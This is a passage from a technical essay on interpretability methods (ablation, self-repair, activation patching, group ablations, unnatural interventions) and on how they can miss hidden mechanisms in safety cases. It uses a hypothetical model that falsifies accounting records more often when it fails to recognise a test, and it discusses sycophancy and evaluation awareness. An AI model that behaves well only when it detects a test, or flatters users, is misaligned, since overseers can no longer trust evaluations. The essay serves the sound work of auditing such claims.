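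Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then tested individual heads in several families of models, on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. It measured self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

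Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied a lot between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrected and its prediction improved.

Some of the repair didn't involve another component taking over. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and this rescaling amplifies the stream by 2%. The logit then changes by

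0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

More than half of the expected loss has disappeared. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that rescaling could offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

They also found that a small number of neurons did much of the repair, often by a mechanism they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, so that together they add 0.3x. When a researcher removes the head, the neuron's subtraction disappears too, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. This looks like a repair of 0.7x, although no component has taken over the head's job. In 2024 the authors thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single clear explanation.

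### Opposition that exists before the ablation

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until something fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in that sense, calling the backup name-copying heads in GPT-2 dormant. In its experiment, the right name initially led by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers reduced that lead by 0.28 logits, or 11%, compared with the 5% that Wang and colleagues had reported. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

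The researchers' own measurements don't quite fit the description "dormant". The eight backups already contributed 0.57 to the lead in the untouched model, about a third of the 1.68 they contributed after the name movers were removed. Their contribution also grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers.

A different explanation fits these numbers better. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is mostly the release of an opposing push that existed before the ablation.

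Researchers asked four chat models, each from a different family and with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge statements "true" or "false". Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers reduced the strength of this signal, λ, in steps rather than deleting it. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal activations, at λ = 0 they are halfway between their values on the true and false statements, and at λ = −1 they have their values from the paired statement.

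At each step, they measured how much various later directions contributed to the correct verdict. If those directions were emergency backups, their contributions should stay level for a while and then rise once the signal became too weak. Instead the researchers found something close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part of a direction's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ measures how strongly the rest depends on it. The researchers call a direction a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes the signal, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on. Suppose a counterweight has an own contribution of 1.0 and a γ of −0.4. It contributes 0.6 in the untouched model and 1.0 when the signal is neutral. A researcher who compared only those two states might conclude that the direction had compensated for the missing signal,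 when its contribution rose only because the opposing 0.4 was gone.

Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two held-out strengths, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

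This is good evidence, but it comes from a narrow setting. The main experiment covered one task and the choice of a single token. The researchers also selected directions whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity, so 52 out of 68 isn't an estimate of how common counterweights are in general. Other tasks may still have backups that switch on only after a failure.

The finding also doesn't settle how much of self-repair is due to rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to it, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. The estimates may differ because the interventions do. Swapping in a value from a closely matched statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, while replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text often does.

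Most usefully for a reviewer, compensation can be measured in the untouched model. Ahmad and colleagues could predict roughly which couplings would be strongest from the model's weights alone. A developer who reports a null result can therefore look for opposing components before removing anything, or compare a component's direct effect with its total effect, as McGrath and colleagues did. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that something is offsetting the component.

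The finding also means that a head with a small measured effect may still strongly promote a behaviour. If a head adds x and a counterweight subtracts 0.7x, removing the head changes the output by only 0.3x. This matters for an absence claim, because a head that promotes deception might have almost no net effect on the test prompts but a larger one on prompts where the counterweight is weaker.

Reviewers should also ask how strong the intervention was. Suppose a verdict neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −3. This goes well beyond removing the signal, because it moves the neuron three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does. Results at several strengths are therefore more informative than a single deletion.

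None of this solves the problem of the two rocks. In overdetermination, each cause hides the other's effect because either one alone is enough to produce the outcome. This differs from a counterweight, which hides part of one cause's effect.

### How much remains visible

One reasonable reply to Mueller's argument is that repair is usually partial. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation below 100% still leaves a signal that ablation can detect. Rushing and Nanda add that researchers looking for a circuit only need to identify which components matter, and that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest. If repair hides 70% of an effect of 3.0, the remaining 0.9 will still stand out among heads whose effects are close to zero.

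This defence works better for mapping a circuit than for claiming that something is absent. If a developer ignores effects smaller than 0.1, a true effect of 0.3 with 70% repair will be measured as 0.09 and left out of the report. Rushing and Nanda also warn that repair can be complete on narrow tasks.

Another reply is that effects in a neural network often add up, so each cause contributes something detectable. Mueller accepted that this is generally true, and acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

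*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) supports this reply. It examines how models that process both images and text respond when a picture conflicts with what they have learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers identified 21 heads that promoted the answer from prior knowledge. Removing all 21 flipped some of the model's answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, no single head's removal flipped the answer. Recording only the final answers would have hidden most of the heads' influence in the single-head tests, but single removals still reduced the prior answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

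The accounting company from earlier used the less sensitive measure, a count of falsified records. Because each record is either falsified or not, suppressing one cause of good conduct could make falsification noticeably more likely on many tasks without changing the count much. The company could also have reported the change in the model's probability of falsifying each record.

Other results suggest more serious redundancy. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from removing each one alone. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), which tests an unusual design for the MLP block, removing a single unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words had almost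 no effect on the model's predictions. The distinction did affect the predictions, but training had spread it across many units.

These findings suggest that redundancy is a practical problem, but none of them demonstrates the two-rock case in a large language model. To demonstrate it, researchers would need to find two components that are both active in the unmodified model, then show that each is enough without the other and that removing either one has no measurable effect. Ye's tasks are much simpler than ordinary language. The GPT-2 backups are a closer match, but they contribute more after the name movers are removed, which is more like preemption.

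Partial redundancy can also make a safety argument fail. If two causes each hide most of the other's effect, both can fall below the threshold a developer uses. Mueller adds that the missed causes may not be random, because models may represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A method that misses a tenth of all mechanisms might therefore miss most of those of one kind.

### Sycophancy, refusal and test awareness

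*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* was mostly about simple behaviours such as grammatical agreement, but similar experiments now cover traits that matter more for safety. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and separates it into three types. For one type, removing ten important heads together had 0.963 times the effect of removing them separately and adding up the results. For the other two, the ratio was between 1.27 and 1.48. (The paper uses "redundant" for ratios *below* 1, whereas redundancy in Mueller's sense pushes the ratio above 1.)

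The higher ratios are weaker evidence of hidden backups than they may seem, because the study measured effects by KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities moved. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Two heads that push equally hard in the same direction would therefore produce about four times the divergence of one, or twice the sum of their separate effects, even without any redundancy. For reviewers, the more important result is that the ten heads together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of their layer's causal effect, so a null result from removing one of them would be very little evidence about whether the model was sycophantic.

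The well-known steering results on refusal give some evidence against redundancy. If suppressing one direction makes a model stop refusing, then nothing else was enough to produce refusals on those prompts without it, though something else might be on other prompts. Getting more refusals by adding the direction is weaker evidence, because several directions could each have that effect. So a reviewer shouldn't assume that a model has a single refusal direction just because one direction works well for steering.

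If the model keeps refusing after researchers suppress the direction, either the direction was never important or something else can do the same job. Redundancy makes a safeguard harder to disable, which a developer might welcome, but it would also make a hidden goal harder to find. In either case, researchers have to suppress the candidate directions together to find out whether they are redundant.

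More direct evidence suggests that "test awareness" is a label for several abilities that don't always occur together. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and checked whether models that scored high on one measure also scored high on others. Only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. These correlations compare whole models with each other, so they don't show how many directions represent test awareness inside any one model.

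One of those abilities seems to be recognising a test by its format. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, distinguished test conversations from ordinary ones moderately well, scoring 0.676 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked casual, its score fell to 0.508. If a developer builds a steering direction by comparing benchmark questions with everyday chats, that direction may mostly represent format. Suppressing it in a realistic office simulation might remove very little, because the simulation doesn't look like a benchmark.

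In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied activations in six open models. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with the model's conversation partner described as a real user in one prompt and as an AI evaluator in the other. In every model, this direction distinguished tests from ordinary prompts with a score above 0.7 in the best layer. But the location of the information varied. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, activations at the prompt's last token separated the two kinds of prompt only in the earliest layers, while activations averaged over all tokens also separated them in the middle layers. Steering at one position could therefore leave the information available at others.

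The direction can also change during training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 would mean they were identical. If a developer removed the old direction from the fine-tuned model, about 48% of the signal along the new one would remain (1 − 0.72²).

Heidari and colleagues also found that steering four of the models towards the test direction could increase how often they wrote about being tested, but steering them away from it didn't reliably reduce it. The null result is weak evidence of a second source of test awareness, because the six models had shown no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of their responses before steering, which left little to reduce. Reviewers should check whether an experiment had room to show the effect.

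In the accounts example, suppose the company's model recognises 500 of the 1,000 simulated tasks as tests. In 400 of them, the format and the content each reveal the test, in 50 only the format does, and in another 50 only the content does. When the model fails to recognise one of these tests, it is 20 percentage points more likely to falsify the records. Suppressing its recognition of the format would affect only the 50 tasks that the format alone reveals, raising the expected number of falsified records from four to 14. Suppressing its recognition of the content would have the same effect. Suppressing both would raise the number to 104.

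The company could reasonably describe a rise of ten records as limited, and adding the results of the two separate experiments would suggest a total rise of 20 instead of 100. Suppressing both directions together would reveal the difference, but only if the researchers had already identified both. To look for a missed direction, they could train a new probe on the model's activations after the suppression. If the probe could still tell tests from ordinary work, the model would still have information it could use to recognise a test, and a null result from the suppression would be weak evidence that its good conduct didn't depend on recognising tests.

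## What each direction of patching leaves out

A component that shows no effect in one direction of activation patching may show a large effect in the other. Noising puts altered activations into a normal run to show what breaks a behaviour, while denoising puts normal activations into an altered run to show what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric, because noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

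### AND gates and OR gates

In the earlier example with a ceiling, two heads each sent 3 units to a later component that passed on at most 3. Either head was enough, which makes this an OR gate. Now suppose the later component subtracts 3 from whatever it receives and passes on the rest, so that it needs both heads. This is an AND gate:

OR: output = min(3, a + b)

AND: output = max(0, a + b − 3)

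Both heads send 3 units on the normal prompt and nothing on the altered prompt. A researcher who patches only head A gets these outputs:

| Run | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 3 | 3 |
| Normal prompt, head A altered (noising) | 3 | 0 |
| Altered prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Altered prompt, head A normal (denoising) | 3 | 0 |

Noising head A doesn't change the OR gate's output, because head B still supplies 3 units, but it removes the AND gate's whole output. Denoising head A alone restores the OR gate's output but not the AND gate's, because head B is still missing. The results for head B are the same. Noising therefore finds components that must work together but misses substitutes, and denoising does the reverse.

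Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the representations of both words. Denoising from a prompt of random words finds only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't help while "Peace" is missing, but the neuron's saved activation already reflects both words, so restoring it is enough. Denoising can thus credit a late component with work that earlier ones did.

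### Sorting GPT-2's connections into gates

Most automated circuit searches use noising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out what these searches miss. They added the ADDER gate, where the inputs add up and both directions of patching find all of them. They also studied the connections between components instead of the components.

The first experiment tested three search methods on a tiny transformer whose two heads fed each kind of gate in turn. With noising, all three methods found both heads in the AND and ADDER gates, but none found both in the OR gate. A greedy search, which discards connections one at a time, found only one head, because discarding either head made the other essential. The order of the search determined which one it kept. A method that learns which connections to keep also found only one, and which one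 depended on its random starting values. The third method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients while all the others stay in place, found neither. With denoising, all three methods found both heads in the OR gate but missed heads in the AND gate in the same ways.

The researchers then searched GPT-2 small in both directions. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed the output very little. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because removing a connection is a form of noising, and OR connections were defined as ones that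 noising had not found.

A better test of the combined search was to delete the circuits it found. On three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, deleting a circuit found with both directions hurt GPT-2's performance more than deleting an equally large one found with noising alone. This suggests that deleting the noising circuits left working substitutes in the model. The combined search also gave more consistent results across runs.

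However, when the researchers removed everything except a circuit, the two kinds of circuit reproduced GPT-2's behaviour about equally well. This fits Wang and colleagues' point that checking whether a circuit can do the task won't reveal substitutes it leaves out.

The number of OR connections depends on the search method, so reviewers also shouldn't treat it as a fact about the model. The greedy search found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds of connection, while the other methods found far fewer OR connections. The labels are reliable only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. If the denoising circuit is much larger, many ADDER connections are mislabeled as OR.

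### The interaction inside a noising result

Real components are rarely pure AND or OR gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula that covers everything in between. It needs four runs. Write Y(rest, component) for the score when the rest of the model works from one prompt and the component's activation comes from another. Then:

noising effect = Y(normal, normal) − Y(normal, altered)

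denoising effect = Y(altered, normal) − Y(altered, altered)

Both lines make the same change to the same component, and differ only in what the rest of the model is computing at the time. The interaction is the difference between them:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because it measures what the component contributes while everything that bypasses it stays at its altered value. Rearranging gives their decomposition:

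noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

(They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, but some authors use that name for the denoising effect, so a reviewer should check which runs a paper compared.)

The decomposition is 0 = 3 − 3 for one head in the OR gate, 3 = 0 + 3 for one head in the AND gate, and 1.5 = 1.5 + 0 for one head in an ADDER gate where each head sends 1.5 units. A negative interaction means the rest of the model makes the component less necessary, and a positive one means the component depends on the rest.

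The identity is true by definition, but the size of the interaction in a real model has to be measured. The researchers did this in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each altered prompt, three unrelated names replaced the original names, so that no name appeared twice. The table gives the effects, in logits, for five of the 144 heads, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

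| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

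For L9H9, 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, so noising reveals about a ninth of the head's pure effect. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th. L9H6 has the second-largest pure effect of any head, but noising makes it look as if it works against the right answer.

Ranking by the pure effect creates the opposite problem. L5H5 helps detect repeated names, and the altered prompt has none, so restoring that head alone has almost no effect. A developer who kept the top 26 heads would lose important ones under either ranking. Neither number measures a head's true importance, and a safety case that reports a small effect should give both.

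### Agreement between the directions can mislead

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the two rankings across several tasks and models, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the prompt used three unrelated names. The rankings could differ more in larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task about completing the year in which an event ended.

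The researchers proved a bound that explains much of this pattern:

|interaction| ≤ change in the component × change in the rest × maximum curvature

Curvature here measures how far the later layers depart from a straight-line response. If they respond in a straight line, the interaction is zero. Otherwise, similar prompts keep it small because neither the component nor the rest of the model changes much. (The interaction is also close to zero in most of the artificial models that researchers use as benchmarks, which makes those models easier to analyse than real ones.)

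Agreement between the two directions is weak reassurance when the prompts are very similar, because patching can miss a component that does the same thing on both. When the altered prompt only swaps the names, a name still appears twice, and noising leaves L5H5 out of the top 26. With unrelated names, L5H5 ranks second.

### Some supposed backups are not substitutes

A negative interaction suggests that something else can do a component's job, but not what that something is. To find out, researchers have to remove components together. For two heads:

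effect of removing both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The OR gate gives 3 = 0 + 0 + 3, and the AND gate gives 3 = 3 + 3 − 3. The signs are the reverse of those in the single-component formula. Substitutes now have a positive cross-interaction because each matters more once the other is gone.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed GPT-2's three name movers and remeasured the backup heads. L10H2 behaved as a backup should, with its noising effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But for L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, the effect changed by at most 0.02. All three have negative interactions and resemble name movers, but they don't seem to take over when the name movers are removed.

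This is surprising because Wang and colleagues had identified all eight backups by removing the same name movers. The teams' different methods may partly explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the output and replaced activations with averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage from removing each head and took replacement activations from a single altered prompt. A head's direct contribution can grow without its removal becoming more harmful if later components offset the growth. A developer who claims a model has a backup for a safeguard should therefore remove the main mechanism and show that removing the backup then does more harm than before.

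### Causes that disappear before the output

Both directions usually score the model's final output, which creates a different blind spot. Mueller explains it with another of Ned Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, meaning that it doesn't always hold from one end of a chain to the other, even when it holds at each link.

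The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose a head activates two neurons, one that raises a logit by 2 and one that lowers it by 2. Removing only the first neuron lowers the logit by 2, so that neuron matters. But removing the head silences both neurons and leaves the logit unchanged, so the head looks irrelevant to a researcher who measures only the logit.

Mueller cites conditions under which this can't happen. One set requires that the middle component lies on every path from the cause to the effect, and that the cause can produce every value the middle component takes. Individual neurons and heads rarely meet these conditions, because information can take many routes around them. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer lies on every path from earlier components to later ones, but it is usually too large to interpret.

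The practical fix is to score an internal component as well as the output. Mueller tried this on a circuit for continuing numbered lists that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The original circuit contained a layer 3 feature that promoted the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that fed into it. When Mueller scored that feature's activation instead of the next word, he found a chain of causes from detectors for particular numbers to detectors for lists of numbers and then to detectors for increasing sequences.

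The accounting company's researchers could do the same with test recognition. They could remove components and measure the activity of the direction that represents "this is a test", instead of counting falsified records. This might reveal causes of test recognition that don't change the number of falsified records. It would also produce a longer list, including components that don't affect the model's behavior. Mueller, for example, found features for a particular citation format, which probably reflected the sampled texts more than how the model counts.

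### Running both directions and varying the prompts

The easiest remedy is to patch in both directions. This roughly doubles the work of a noising search and finds both inputs to a simple AND or OR gate. For cases without matched prompts, Mueller suggests a version that removes a component where it is active and also switches it on where it isn't.

Denoising has a serious limitation for absence claims, though. It can explain a difference in behaviour between two sets of prompts, but the developer has to find those prompts first. In the 400 accounting tasks, the format and content each reveal the test, so noising the format alone changes nothing. To denoise the format, the company would need versions of those tasks that the model took for real work. In the earlier example, the model would falsify about 80 more records on them (20% of 400), and restoring the format signal would bring the number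 back down. But a company that had such tasks would already have seen the extra falsified records.

Researchers should also vary the prompts, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts being compared. In the name task, changing a name shows where the model stores names. Swapping the two names throughout the sentence changes the correct name but keeps its position the same, so this test misses components that track position. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming that a circuit is complete.

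New prompts often reveal new components, but these don't necessarily belong to a new mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five Pythia models. They varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found for only one frequency group usually helped with the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different circuits.

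This is good evidence that a search returns one of several workable circuits, at least for simple tasks in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which is sensible for describing a stable mechanism. For a claim that a mechanism is absent, pooling the results of all the runs is safer, because a connection that appears in only some of them may be a substitute.

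### Removing groups

Some causes show no effect in either direction of patching, on any prompt. Suppose a model recognises a test if it detects either a familiar layout (A) and a grading rubric (B), or an implausible company name (C) and invented bank details (D). Noising A does nothing because C and D are still enough, and denoising A does nothing because B is still missing. The interaction is also zero. The same holds for B, C and D.

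Testing components in pairs solves this case. Noising one component from each route, such as A and C, stops the recognition, and denoising both components of one route restores it. Testing pairs also corrects less extreme errors. On the task about years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP in GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) likewise found three heads in the name-task circuit, including L9H9, that had almost no effect when patched one at a time but contributed substantially in pairs.

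The trouble is the number of groups, which is already large for GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues report that ablating every head once, on 48 prompts and a single graphics processor (GPU), took 2.9 seconds in GPT-2 small and 180 seconds in Llama 3.1 8B. At those speeds, exhaustive tests would take roughly this long:

| Model | Heads | Pairs | Time for pairs | Triples | Time for triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
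| GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 26 hours | 178,433,024 | 1 year |

With a thousand GPUs, a developer could test every set of three attention heads in Llama in about nine hours, but testing every set of four would take three months. These estimates leave out the model's other components, and safety cases are usually about far larger models.

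Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test. They can reasonably group components that do the same job, since Chen and colleagues found that OR connections in the name task almost always came from heads with the same function, but this requires already knowing the functions. Building groups up from pairs is less reliable. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) measured how well one attention head could substitute for another and found that a head can sometimes replace another but not the reverse. It also warns that scores for pairs don't generally predict how well a larger group will work, partly because several removed heads may depend on the same substitute.

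Ablating large groups can also mislead. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name when it is ablated, so ablating them too restores some of the lost score. A small effect from a large group may therefore be the sum of large effects that cancel, and developers should report results for several group sizes.

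It isn't clear how often group ablations reveal something that single ablations miss. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features three at a time from a model of cell biology and found that only seven of 5,000 joint effects exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Despite the title, this is evidence against hidden substitutes of the OR kind, which would make the joint effect larger than the sum. But the study tested only eight triples, in a model very unlike a chatbot.

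### Retesting after removing known causes

If researchers already know one cause, they can look for its substitutes without testing every group. Gong and colleagues remove the known components and then score each remaining one by how much its importance has grown:

growth = effect after removing the known causes − effect in the intact model

For GPT-2's three name movers, this takes 284 runs (two ablation runs for each of the other 141 heads, plus two shared runs), compared with 10,296 for all pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the whole procedure took six minutes.

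It worked well on the name task. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score that used only the intact model. The researchers also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the main cause is gone. (The counterweights discussed earlier are easier to find because they are already active.)

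The 94.1% figure depends on the backup labels from 2022, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results cast doubt on some of those labels. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across 12 further tests, the growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

The method's biggest weakness is that it depends on removing the right components first. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, worse than chance. A developer who has found no sign of a dangerous mechanism doesn't know which components to remove. Retesting is therefore most useful after denoising or a group ablation has found a first candidate, or for checking whether a known safeguard has a backup.

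### The misses that remain

The layout-and-rubric example generalises to describe what a search has ruled out. Suppose a behaviour has several alternative routes, and each route needs several components of its own. Noising breaks the behaviour only if it hits at least one component in every route, so the group of patched components must be at least as large as the number of routes. Denoising restores the behaviour only if it supplies every component of one route, so the group must be at least as large as the route with the fewest components.

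A search that tests every pair in both directions will therefore miss a mechanism with three routes of three components each. In this idealised case, a developer who has tested all groups of up to s components can rule out only mechanisms with at most s routes, or with a route of at most s components. A developer who tested only some of those groups cannot rule out even all of these mechanisms. In real mechanisms, patching a smaller group often has a partial effect, which a sensitive score may pick up, but nobody can assume this in advance.

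Patching larger groups doesn't help if the prompts never activate the mechanism. When a component has the same activation on the normal and altered prompts, swapping it in either direction changes nothing. If the company's model would falsify records only when a particular supplier's name appears in the prompt, and none of the 1,000 tasks include that name, the components that detect it could stay inactive. Patching every pair and triple of heads would then give the same null result.

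## When an intervention creates effects the untouched model does not have

The errors described so far make researchers miss causes. An intervention can also lead them to identify a false cause, by changing the model's behaviour through a route that the model never uses by itself. For example, a developer might train a direction in activation space, suppress it, see the model deceive less often, and conclude that the mechanism for deception is gone when the model's own route to deception is still there.

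### States the model never reaches

When researchers patch part of an activation, they combine numbers from two runs, and those numbers may never occur together in an unpatched run. Suppose a model stores a date as a month and a day. Copying the day from 31 January into 12 February gives 31 February. Both numbers are ordinary, but later layers have never processed the combination.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can create activations the untouched model does not produce. Suppose the activations for one kind of prompt fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for almost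 any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

The researchers also checked three common methods on real models. The first is steering with an average difference. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains one or more directions so that patching along them changes the output as intended. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other. Grant and colleagues also mention published experiments with much larger interventions, which multiplied features by up to 15.

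An unnatural activation is often harmless. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and adding v has no effect on the layer's output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 7 makes no difference even if 7 never occurs. But harmlessness depends on the claim. Adding v might still change individual terms inside the multiplication, so a claim about those terms could be wrong even though the output is the same.

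The harmful cases are easier to understand with a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed. It sorts inputs into A and B using three units, each of which outputs zero unless its total input is positive. The answer is A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The researchers steered each B input towards A, using the difference between the two average activations:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
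|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both B inputs now produce A, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Anyone who judged the experiment by the outputs alone would wrongly conclude that it had reproduced how the network recognises A.

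Unit 3 can also change the output in contexts the test doesn't cover. An extended version of the network has a third possible answer, C, and an extra number that represents context. When that number is below 0.75, the first steered input still produces A. Between 0.75 and 1, it produces C, which the untouched network wouldn't do in that range. A researcher who tested only low values would think the intervention had no such effect. Nobody can test every context in a real model, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the altered activations are from natural ones.

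They also propose a remedy for trained interventions. It collects natural activations that already have the properties the patched activation should have, averages them, and penalises the patch for differing from that average:

total loss = behavioural loss + ε × difference from the natural average

The weight ε sets how much the penalty matters. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε made the patched activations more natural without making the patch less accurate. The researchers then trained patches on artificial data with ten classes, using only a version of the penalty that covered the relevant directions. The distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. These patches also worked better on classes left out of training. Across runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

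This is promising, but mostly for artificial data. The penalty reduces harmless differences along with harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden route could still be active when the difference is smaller. An average can also be a poor target. In the three-unit network, the two A activations average to zero in every unit, which the network would classify as B.

### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

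Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that training a direction can make a component look important when it isn't. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, (0, 0) on "The manager" and (2, 0) on "The managers". Later layers ignore the first number and add the second to the logit for "are". The component therefore encodes whether the noun is plural but has no influence on the verb. Patching in the whole activation from "The managers" correctly shows no effect.

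Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it gives

(0, 0) + (1, 1) = (1, 1)

and the logit for "are" rises by 1. The first number varies between the prompts but is disconnected from the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary on these prompts. Patching along the diagonal converts variation in the first number into a change in the second.

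The rest of the difference is (1, −1), which would lower the logit by 1. Patching the whole activation includes both parts, and their effects on the logit cancel.

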